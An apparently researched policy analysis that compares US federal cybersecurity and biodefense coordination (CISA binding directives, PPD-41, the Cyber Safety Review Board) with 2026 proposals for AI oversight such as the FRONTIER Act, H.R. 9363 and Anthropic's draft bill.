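Companies and researchers disclose more than 40,000 software flaws a year, but only about 200 a year are confirmed to be used by attackers, according to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025). An agency that works through the list by severity will spend most of its time on flaws nobody exploits. It may also leave important flaws unfixed, because attackers often combine several lower-rated ones to get deeper into a network.

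CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive from November 2021, created a public catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities and required agencies to fix everything in it. CISA lists a flaw if it has an official identification number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and there is a clear fix. Agencies had six months to fix flaws whose identification numbers were assigned before 2021 and two weeks to fix all others, though CISA could change these deadlines in grave cases.

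In the example below, the agency, the flaw and the dates are invented, but the rules are those of the 2021 directive.

1. **March 1, 2023.** A security company tells CISA that criminals are breaking in through a newly numbered flaw in a file-transfer program. The program's maker has already released a patch.
2. **March 2.** CISA accepts the evidence and adds the flaw to the catalog, with a deadline of March 16.
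3. **March 3.** The River Gauge Administration finds the program on 40 servers. A cloud company runs five of them, so it has to report their status to the agency, which remains responsible for them.
4. **March 10.** The agency has patched 38 servers. The patch would break old software on the other two.
5. **March 15.** CISA grants no waivers, so the agency cuts the last two servers off from the rest of its network, which counts as removing them.
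6. **Throughout.** Sensors report each server's status to a federal dashboard. If the agency had not connected to the dashboard, it would have to file an update every two weeks.

If the agency had missed the deadline, CISA would have asked about the difficulty and worked with it on a plan. CISA also sends a yearly status report to the secretary, the budget office and the National Cyber Director, so a persistent problem could reach people with more influence. But the directive carried no penalty for lateness, as SecurityWeek noted. FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) quoted Jeanette Manfra, then a senior DHS cyber official, as saying, "We don't have the authority to slap some fine on." She added that the department would not throw an agency off the internet either.

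The two-week deadline is also slow compared with the attackers. By CISA's figures, attackers were using 42 percent of exploited flaws on the day the flaws became public, and half within two days, so the deadline mostly protects agencies that attackers have not reached yet.

### Did agencies patch faster?

GAO measured the effect of an earlier DHS directive, from May 2015, that gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws DHS's scanners found on their internet-facing systems. Agencies had never had a deadline for this before. For its February 2020 review, GAO analyzed DHS's scanning data for the whole civilian government and looked closely at 12 agencies, chosen at random from those that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity.

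| Year (May 21 to May 20) | Critical flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws on time. DHS partly credited the clear deadline for the early improvement. That is plausible, but these figures can't prove it, because they cover neither patching before the directive nor organizations outside the government. DHS was also sending every agency a weekly list of its flaws, which may have helped as much as the order.

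DHS blamed the drop in the last year on the 35-day partial government shutdown of 2018–19, when many of the people who fix flaws were on furlough. The shutdown probably explains only part of it. It could have delayed fixes for flaws found during those 35 days or in the 30 days before, about 18 percent of the year. If flaws had appeared evenly through the year, and agencies had fixed none of the affected ones on time but kept up their 85 percent rate for the rest, the on-time rate would have been about 70 percent, well above the actual 61. A backlog after the shutdown or a burst of new flaws around that time might account for the difference.

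Federal agencies may patch faster than private organizations for reasons other than binding directives, because the two groups differ in staff, equipment and the help they get from CISA. Scans of both groups from before and after a directive would be better evidence than comparing them only afterward, because they would show whether the gap changed. This comparison could still understate the directive's effect, since companies also use CISA's public catalog.

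The 2021 directive unintentionally created a cleaner test of whether deadlines speed up fixes. It gave agencies six months to fix a flaw numbered in December 2020 but two weeks to fix one numbered a few weeks later, though both were in the same catalog and attackers had used both. If the same agencies fixed the later flaws much sooner, the shorter deadline would be the most likely reason.

### Orders that are harder to check

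DHS's scanners can detect only internet-facing systems. DHS independently checked compliance with two of the five directives that GAO reviewed and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three.

One of those three, from September 2016, gave agencies 45 days to secure vulnerable network equipment such as firewalls. They had fixed about half of the devices after six months and reported finishing in October 2018, almost two years late. DHS accepted that every agency had finished, but two of the 12 that GAO examined could not show that they had.

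Even independent checks can give very different impressions of compliance. A 2017 directive set several technical requirements for email and web security. By May 2019, agencies had met each requirement on between 83 and 99 percent of their internet domains, but only 7 percent of agencies had met all the requirements on all their domains. The second figure reflects a harsh standard for an agency with thousands of websites.

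Agencies were slowest to fix the hardest problems. A 2018 directive covered the government's most important systems, and by the fall of 2019 DHS had found 196 serious weaknesses in them. Agencies missed the 30-day deadline for fixing 160 of these. Many of those 160 needed new equipment or a redesigned network, which takes more than a month. DHS also fell behind, completing 73 of the 142 assessments it owed in fiscal 2019, and cited a lack of resources.

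GAO recommended that DHS verify some of the fixes agencies reported themselves, chosen according to risk. CISA has since gained a better view inside agencies' networks. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) explains that a later directive, BOD 23-01, made agencies report their flaws automatically, and CISA attached new patching deadlines to those reports only afterward. That order makes sense because a deadline has little effect if nobody can tell which agencies missed it.

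### Where the orders stop

The law exempts national security systems, along with Pentagon and intelligence systems whose compromise would seriously damage those agencies' missions. CISA also can't give orders to private companies, states or hospitals. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," Chris Butera of CISA told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. He encouraged everyone else to treat the directives as best practice.

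The orders do reach some companies through government purchasing. Contractors that run federal systems have to follow a directive if their contracts require it, and the latest directive tells agencies to review their contracts for this purpose. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, has made matching rules mandatory from December 7, 2026. Cloud companies that want federal customers will have to comply, which may also benefit their private customers.

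### New directives in 2025 and 2026

CISA has used its emergency power to set very short deadlines. In September 2025, for example, it gave agencies until the end of the next day to check and patch Cisco firewalls that hackers were exploiting.

The June 2026 AI order gave CISA 30 days to release its directives "and other guidance". Directives can help with the order's first aim, defending civilian agencies' systems faster, but getting defensive tools to states and small operators takes money and willing partners. Because CISA can't give orders to the officials responsible for military and classified systems, the White House separately told them to take "appropriate and expeditious action".

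CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on June 10, only eight days after the order. Its announcement did not mention the order, and CISA had probably been working on the directive already. The new directive replaced the 2021 one and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems, and it sets deadlines according to four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities?
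- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would a successful attack give partial or total control?

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to CyberScoop. In the most serious cases, they must also check whether someone broke in before the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says the deadlines set in days range from 3 to 60. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

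CISA expects AI to uncover more flaws and help attackers exploit them sooner, so agencies can't treat every flaw as urgent. *After Cheap Discovery* supports the change but notes that the government now knowingly leaves some flaws open with no deadline, and that the upgrade meant to fix them may never come.

CISA soon used the short deadlines. On October 27, agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

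Earlier that month, a coalition had asked CISA for a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. According to Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, hackers had attacked such systems in the water sector over the summer, and government auditors had found that federal agencies had not taken required steps to protect their own. Operators often can't patch these systems without shutting them down, so a two-week or three-day deadline would be a poor fit.

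### What the orders achieved

Binding directives settle who decides, but only for civilian networks. When more than 50 agencies could not turn off an outdated form of email encryption because their vendors did not allow it, DHS negotiated with the vendors and gave the agencies a temporary exception. The agencies accepted that they needed DHS's permission, which they had never accepted of a White House cyber coordinator.

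The binding orders also changed what agencies did. DHS could count how many flaws agencies fixed and how many days the fixes took, and no other remedy so far has produced evidence that specific. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the orders.

CISA can issue directives quickly in an emergency, as its same-day order on SolarWinds showed. But its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it against at least one victim. Directives also don't give agencies the staff to carry them out, as the 2018–19 government shutdown suggests.

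Every administration since Obama's has used this power. CISA issued the June 2026 directive while it had an acting director and a reduced staff. Writing an order takes few people, but checking that about 99 agencies comply takes many more.

### The nearest power in biodefense

Biodefense has no equivalent authority for preparedness. No health agency can order other departments to fix, by a set date, a weakness that an exercise exposed.

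The closest comparison is the Federal Select Agent Program. Under a 2002 law, laboratories that hold listed pathogens must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, have their staff screened by the FBI and accept inspections. The rules apply to universities, companies and federal laboratories, including military ones, and violators can face fines or prosecution. In July 2019 the CDC suspended work on listed pathogens at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after inspectors found safety problems. The laboratory did not resume full operations until the following spring. CISA has no such power over Army networks and can't shut down civilian ones.

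The pathogen rules are much harder to change, however. CISA can add a flaw to its catalog within a day, while changing the list of pathogens normally requires a formal regulation. The program controls who may handle dangerous material but has no authority over the country's readiness for an outbreak.

A directive on readiness would be difficult to write. CISA can scan a network from outside, but someone would have to visit a hospital to find out whether its isolation rooms work. An order limited to federal agencies would also cover relatively few hospitals, mainly those run by Veterans Affairs, the military and the Indian Health Service.

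## Divided responsibility with written roles

The government can also leave the work divided and write down which agency does which part. This is the least disruptive remedy for fragmentation, because no unit moves and no secretary loses authority. Some scholars go further and argue that separate agencies can be safer than a single one.

### The case for keeping agencies apart

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for redundancy in 1969. He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, though administrators treated duplication as waste. An airliner, for example, carries more engines than it needs to fly. If one system fails once in 100 times, two such systems fail together once in 10,000, and three once in a million. Doran notes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that Landau did not claim redundancy always works.

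Landau also thought that duplication exposes mistakes. In a passage quoted in *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), on the military purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, he warned that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The blog's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives an example. The Pentagon was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and learned only after SpaceX built a rival rocket that a launch could cost under $100 million.

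Landau's arithmetic holds only if the systems fail independently. Suppose two agencies each miss one attack in 100, but half of those misses have a common cause, such as a faulty sensor that both agencies use. Both agencies will then miss the same attack about once in every 200 attacks, which is 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

Unlike engines, people can also choose how hard to work. Michael Ting, another political scientist, modeled agencies that make this choice, and each may do less if it expects the other to do the job. As Doran summarizes the model, redundancy made success more likely only when each agency had a moderate chance of succeeding and effort placed little burden on it.

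Anne Joseph O'Connell, a law professor, applied similar reasoning to intelligence in 2006, soon after Congress had put a single director over the intelligence agencies. O'Connell argued that unifying agencies can destroy safeguards and end useful competition, while separate agencies are less prone to groupthink and harder for an interest group to capture. O'Connell also listed drawbacks of redundancy, including poor cooperation and new errors. *Not so smart intelligence*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from the same year, described 16 agencies behaving as "warring tribes" and blamed the new director's post for causing more turf wars.

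O'Connell's argument is strongest for analysis. Two teams that study the same evidence separately may reach different conclusions, which helps if the decision-maker hears about the disagreement. Conflicting advice from two teams is much less useful to a hospital during a cyberattack.

### Agreements instead of mergers

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, usually prefer coordinating agencies to merging them, because Congress rarely has the will to merge agencies and a merger may only turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one. They think this happened to some extent in the 2002 merger that created the Department of Homeland Security.

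Their most common alternative is the memorandum of understanding, a document, often shorter than ten pages, in which agencies divide tasks or agree to share information. In 1954, for example, the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would act against a given party over prescription drug advertising. In 2010 the Defense and Homeland Security departments agreed that senior staff from both would work together on cybersecurity at the NSA.

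Courts generally don't enforce these memoranda, and an agency that dislikes one can stop cooperating. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, but companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009, with the White House involved, the agencies signed a new agreement that gave the lead to the departments managing the land and set timelines for reviews.

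Freeman and Rossi conclude that agencies need a central coordinator when they are in serious conflict, refuse to cooperate or lack the capacity. Agreements therefore work best between agencies that already want to cooperate. Having many agreements doesn't guarantee good coordination. Food safety agencies had 71, and critics still found dangerous gaps.

An agreement that gives each task to one agency also removes the overlap that Landau valued. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, treat how much agencies overlap and how much they coordinate as separate choices, a useful distinction in cybersecurity. Overlap helps detect an intruder, because a second agency may notice what the first missed. Clear roles matter more afterward, when several agencies may respond to the same victim.

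### One lead agency for each sector

In 1998, Clinton's PDD-63 assigned a lead agency to each infrastructure sector, including Treasury for banking, Energy for electric power, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water, and HHS for public health. Each agency was to work with a representative of its sector on a plan to protect it.

Later presidents revised the list, which has had 16 sectors since 2013. In January 2021 Congress wrote the lead agencies' duties into law, in the defense act that also created the National Cyber Director. These agencies must assess risks to their sectors, share information about threats, and help companies prepare for and respond to incidents. CISA leads eight of the sectors.

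The lead agencies have similar duties but very different powers. Federal regulators inspect banks and, since 2022, have required them to report serious cyber incidents within 36 hours. Large electricity companies must meet cybersecurity standards. The EPA has much less power over water cybersecurity. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Three states and two water industry groups sued, a court paused the instruction, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

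In August 2024, GAO reported that the EPA had not assessed cyber risk across the whole water sector, which has nearly 170,000 drinking water and wastewater systems. Earlier that year, GAO reviewed how the lead agencies for four sectors, including energy and health care, were handling ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The agencies had assessed the risk or planned to, but most did not know how widely companies had adopted the recommended defenses.

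Legal power does not help if an agency does not use it. The Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, relied on voluntary guidelines until May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major East Coast fuel supplier. About three weeks later, with no change to its written role, the agency ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents.

An agency also needs staff and contact with companies to carry out its written role. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the advisory council through which agencies and companies had discussed infrastructure threats in private. By July 2026 CISA had a new framework for such discussions, ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In October CISA scheduled a yearlong review of its capabilities while it rebuilds after the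 staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

### Who does what in a cyberattack

In July 2016, Barack Obama issued the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), known as PPD-41, which divided responsibility for responding to cyber incidents. His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said it would help answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

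| Task | Who leads | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice, through the FBI | Investigate, collect evidence, identify the attacker and other victims |
| Asset response | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help the victim fix its systems and warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Director of National Intelligence | Analyze the threat and share what the agencies know |
| The victim's own affairs | The victim, if it is a federal agency | Keep operating, meet legal duties, inform staff and the public |

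The government usually stays out of the last task when the victim is a private company. The sector's lead agency then tries to understand the wider effects, as HHS would after an attack on a hospital.

The first three tasks run at the same time, and whichever agency hears of an attack first must quickly tell the others. For an incident likely to cause demonstrable harm to the nation, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, either on the order of a White House committee or at the request of two agencies. The group normally includes the three lead agencies and the agency for any affected sector, and companies can join.

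Nobody in the joint group commands the others. Obama wrote that the group would not alter agencies' authority, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment. Policy questions go to the Cyber Response Group at the White House. The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the cyber coordinator "or an equivalent successor" its chair. The provision for a successor was useful because the White House abolished the coordinator's post less than two years later.

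### The SolarWinds response

Within three days of the SolarWinds intrusion becoming public in December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a joint group, with support from the NSA. The FBI investigated and looked for victims, CISA helped agencies examine and repair their networks, and the intelligence agencies tried to identify who was responsible.

On January 5 the group announced that the intruders were probably Russian. About 18,000 customers had received the tainted update, but the intruders had gone further into the networks of far fewer, which the government later counted as nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In April the government imposed sanctions on Russia and stood the group down.

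GAO reviewed the response in January 2022. Agencies told it that a single forum had improved coordination and working with companies had made the response more efficient. But sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult, and investigators had uneven evidence because agencies had kept different amounts of data. Joe Biden's May 2021 cybersecurity order led to common rules on keeping logs.

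The division of roles also left some people unsure who led the whole response. In February 2021 Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it disjointed and asked for a clear leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, the new deputy national security adviser for cyber, was in charge. The three lead agencies could do their own jobs without her, but senators wanted one person to question.

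PPD-41 could not have prevented the intrusion, because the roles it assigns begin only after someone notices an attack. Customers had begun installing the tainted updates in the spring of 2020. Federal sensors mainly detected known signs of attack, and these were new. The private security company FireEye discovered the back door, which the government had missed. Many agencies trusted the same supplier, so their defenses failed together.

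### A board to learn from attacks

Biden's May 2021 order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the independent agency that investigates plane crashes. Its roughly 15 members came from government and industry. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

Separating the reviewers from the responders makes sense. Freeman and Rossi describe a similar split in workplace safety, where one agency writes and enforces the rules and another hears employers' appeals, so that appeals are judged impartially. The board was only partly separate, though, because a Homeland Security official chaired it and CISA supported it. Biden's order told it to start with SolarWinds, but it first reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and never published a review of SolarWinds.

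The board's best-known report, released in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion by hackers linked to China. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials, which let them read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

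The State Department had discovered the intrusion, using an alert it had written itself and detailed logs it paid extra for. This is an example of Landau's redundancy, because one customer's separate checks caught what Microsoft had missed. Microsoft later gave more customers such logs at no extra charge. At a House hearing in June 2024, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every problem cited in the report. It would not have been easy for the FBI or CISA to write that report, because both need Microsoft's cooperation during attacks.

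In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including those of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating how Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies. The department said it was ending a misuse of resources. Biden's officials had asked Congress to establish the board in law, but Congress had not.

### Written roles in biodefense

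Biodefense had written roles too. In 2016, National Security Council staff wrote an outbreak playbook that listed questions to ask at each stage and the agencies that should answer them. Trump administration officials later said newer policies had replaced it. A federal response plan dated March 13, 2020, named HHS as the lead agency for COVID-19, but FEMA took over the operation within a week.

The cyber roles probably lasted because they match what the agencies do every day. The FBI investigates crimes and CISA helps victims whether or not anyone has declared an emergency. Under the pandemic plans, by contrast, HHS was supposed to run an operation far larger than its usual work. SolarWinds was also an easier test because it didn't close schools or fill hospitals, so presidents had less reason to take over.

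### The record on the four questions

| | Sector lead agencies | PPD-41 | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it settle who decides? | Only where the agency can regulate | For each task, but not for the whole response | No; it could only recommend |
| Did it measurably change what agencies did? | Little evidence from the written role alone | A joint response to SolarWinds, but no measure of speed | No clear measure |
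| Did it work in an emergency? | Unevenly | Mostly, once someone had detected the attack | Not its purpose |
| Did it survive a change of president? | Yes, since 1998 | Yes, in 2017 and 2021 | No |

PPD-41's prospects are less certain now. The intelligence center it named was due to close under the August 2025 plan, although the intelligence director's office can still do the center's work. In May 2026 a new industry coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, said its biggest goal was to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*). In late November the administration promised a coordinated effort across the government (White House, 2026, *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*). That effort will still need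 the FBI to investigate and a much smaller CISA to help the victims.

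## Proposals for federal AI oversight, tested against the record

The 2026 proposals for AI oversight reuse most of the remedies that presidents and Congress tried in cybersecurity and biodefense. None of the bills had become law by early December. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bills not enacted by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

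| Proposal | Closest earlier remedy | Who would lead | Power over companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the Commerce testing center into law (H.R. 9363) | Office created by law | The center's director, inside NIST | None; testing stays voluntary | House Science Committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | Office created by law, plus binding rules | Commerce | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Discussion draft; one part became the FRONTIER Act |
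| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Binding orders | Commerce secretary and a new under secretary | Audits, fines and orders to stop a model | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Binding orders, through a court | A judge would rule on blocking a model | A block only for imminent catastrophic risk | Leaked in October; Anthropic promised changes |
| Dario Amodei's November plan | Binding orders | Government, with outside evaluators | Could stop risky training | Published outline |
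| Kevin Frazier's plan for the National Cyber Director | White House office with more authority | The director | None | Proposed in a June article |
| Moving model testing to another department | Merger | Energy, War or State | None added | Early talks in the House |
| Dividing AI rules among agencies | Written roles | Each agency in its own field | Whatever each agency already has | Suggestion from a task force member |

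### Writing the testing center into law

H.R. 9363 is the most modest of the bills. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The center could test a company's models, including for biological risks, if the company signed a voluntary agreement. It would have no power to make or enforce rules.

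The director would get a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would help the center influence decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before Commerce cut off access to it in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says its findings had little influence on what happened. The seat would also be a formal arrangement that Congress could ask about, unlike the center's current informal reporting to a White House office.

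Another clause could cause trouble by barring federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities with information the company gave the center. Without the clause, companies might refuse voluntary tests because the results could lead to an order against them. But the clause might also prevent the government's best testers from giving their evidence to an official with the power to act on it.

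The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In February, two Democratic and two Republican senators had reintroduced their own bill to authorize the center, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2026).

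Solarium's experience suggests that a bill like this has a good chance of passing, because nobody has to give anything up. But a statute gives an office only limited protection. The pandemic office existed in law for a year with no staff. H.R. 9363 improves on that law by setting a deadline for appointing a director, but like that law, it sets no minimum staff. It would also expire after five years, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, the center would survive the change of president in 2029 but need a new law in 2032.

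### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much larger plan on June 4. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have given the testing center $100 million, taken it out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing independent auditors, according to Transformer.

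Safety groups thought the draft offered too little in exchange for the state laws it would block. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said it turned the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not do enough for safety. Transformer judged that the wording on state laws had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress, so the draft's sponsors began to advance its parts separately.

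The most important part became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, among them Trahan, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. It covers any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its requirements grow with the company's size. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets them out:

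- Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks when it releases the model.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization judges whether the company's precautions are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time.

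If the verification organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be extended only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. After that, the company can go to court. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations are crimes.

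Under the FRONTIER Act, a finding by the commerce secretary would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. No earlier remedy in cybersecurity or biodefense makes it so clear who decides. The decision to block Mythos in June was formally Commerce's, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a contest for influence among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and others. They could still lobby the commerce secretary under the act, but the secretary would have to sign a written finding and defend it in court.

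CISA's experience with binding directives also favors the bill, because the directives were easier to enforce when the government could check compliance itself. A verification organization with access to a company's records would provide that kind of check. The bill shares a weakness with professional auditing, because companies would hire their own verifiers. To limit this weakness, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry, and GAO would report on their independence every year.

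The new under secretary's post is less secure. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verifiers, but the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that one line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the commerce secretary fill it without Senate confirmation. If the secretary left the post empty, as the White House did with the pandemic office, nobody would license verifiers and the 72-hour referrals would never begin. The secretary would still have the emergency power but might not learn when to use it.

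Democrats may also hesitate to give the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, the power to halt any model in the country. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has promised an investigation of "corrupt abuse of power" by Lutnick and his department, according to Hendrix and Jackson.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 9925 (119th)*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containment, which means keeping a model inside its developer's test systems (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

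Some safety advocates viewed this version favorably. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another essay on the bill, criticizes it for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the under secretary. The bill would still override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

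### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

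In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor.

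Axios reported in December that Sacks, who advises Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The concern is legitimate, because large developers can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and Anthropic is one of the largest. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by putting the heaviest duties on companies that have spent $10 billion, which few newcomers will have spent. A waiting period would also slow the leading companies more than those behind them.

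Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Compared with the bill written by members of Congress, Anthropic's October draft had looser requirements for evaluators and made it harder to block a model, as a critic of capture would expect from a company's own draft. Anne Joseph O'Connell argues that several agencies are harder to capture than one, and the FRONTIER Act would put one under secretary in charge of both the rules and the licenses. That is a good reason to keep the GAO reports in the bill.

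### Strengthening, moving or dividing what already exists

Frazier would give the National Cyber Director a legal mandate like the trade representative's and the power to keep agencies' cyber rules from contradicting one another. He also urges the president to pay for more technical experts, but Trump's budget would cut the office's funding by $3 million.

A stronger title would probably not have given the office the lead after Mythos, when Trump was listening to others. The power to reconcile agencies' rules could be more useful, because agencies would need the director's agreement. But the plan would not add any power over AI companies, and it covers only cyber risks.

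Moving model testing to another department would change more. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed putting the Commerce center in the Energy, War or State Department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. The War Department includes the NSA, and the Energy Department has the national laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. H.R. 9363 would only let the commerce secretary study moving the center within Commerce.

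The medical stockpile's quick return from Homeland Security to HHS suggests that a unit works best in a department that already has the skills it needs. The NSA has the skills to test AI models' hacking ability, and the national laboratories have those needed for nuclear, chemical and biological testing. Neither is suited to all of the center's work, so a move would probably split the center or make part of its work secondary to its host's mission. A transfer also would not fix the center's main problem, which is that no one has been obliged to act on its results.

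Scott Kupor's idea of dividing AI rules among federal agencies would change existing arrangements the least. Curi reported that Kupor's consultations for the Super Intelligence Force start with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

The infrastructure sectors already divide oversight among lead agencies, and the results depend heavily on each agency's legal powers. Dividing the rules makes sense for AI used in a particular industry, since a bank regulator, for example, knows what a faulty lending model can do. But banks, hospitals and power companies might all use the same general-purpose model, and none of their regulators would be responsible for the company that built it.

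### The proposed Senate committee on AI

Responsibility for AI is also divided within Congress, and several Democratic senators want a select committee, a special panel devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján called for one in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego asked both parties' leaders to set it up at the start of the next Congress, with shared leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

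After the November election, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority, in which Chris Van Hollen was challenging Chuck Schumer. On November 19, John Hickenlooper wrote to both men that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and should consider a select committee. He wrote that it would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were already debating how to limit AI quickly in the new Congress.

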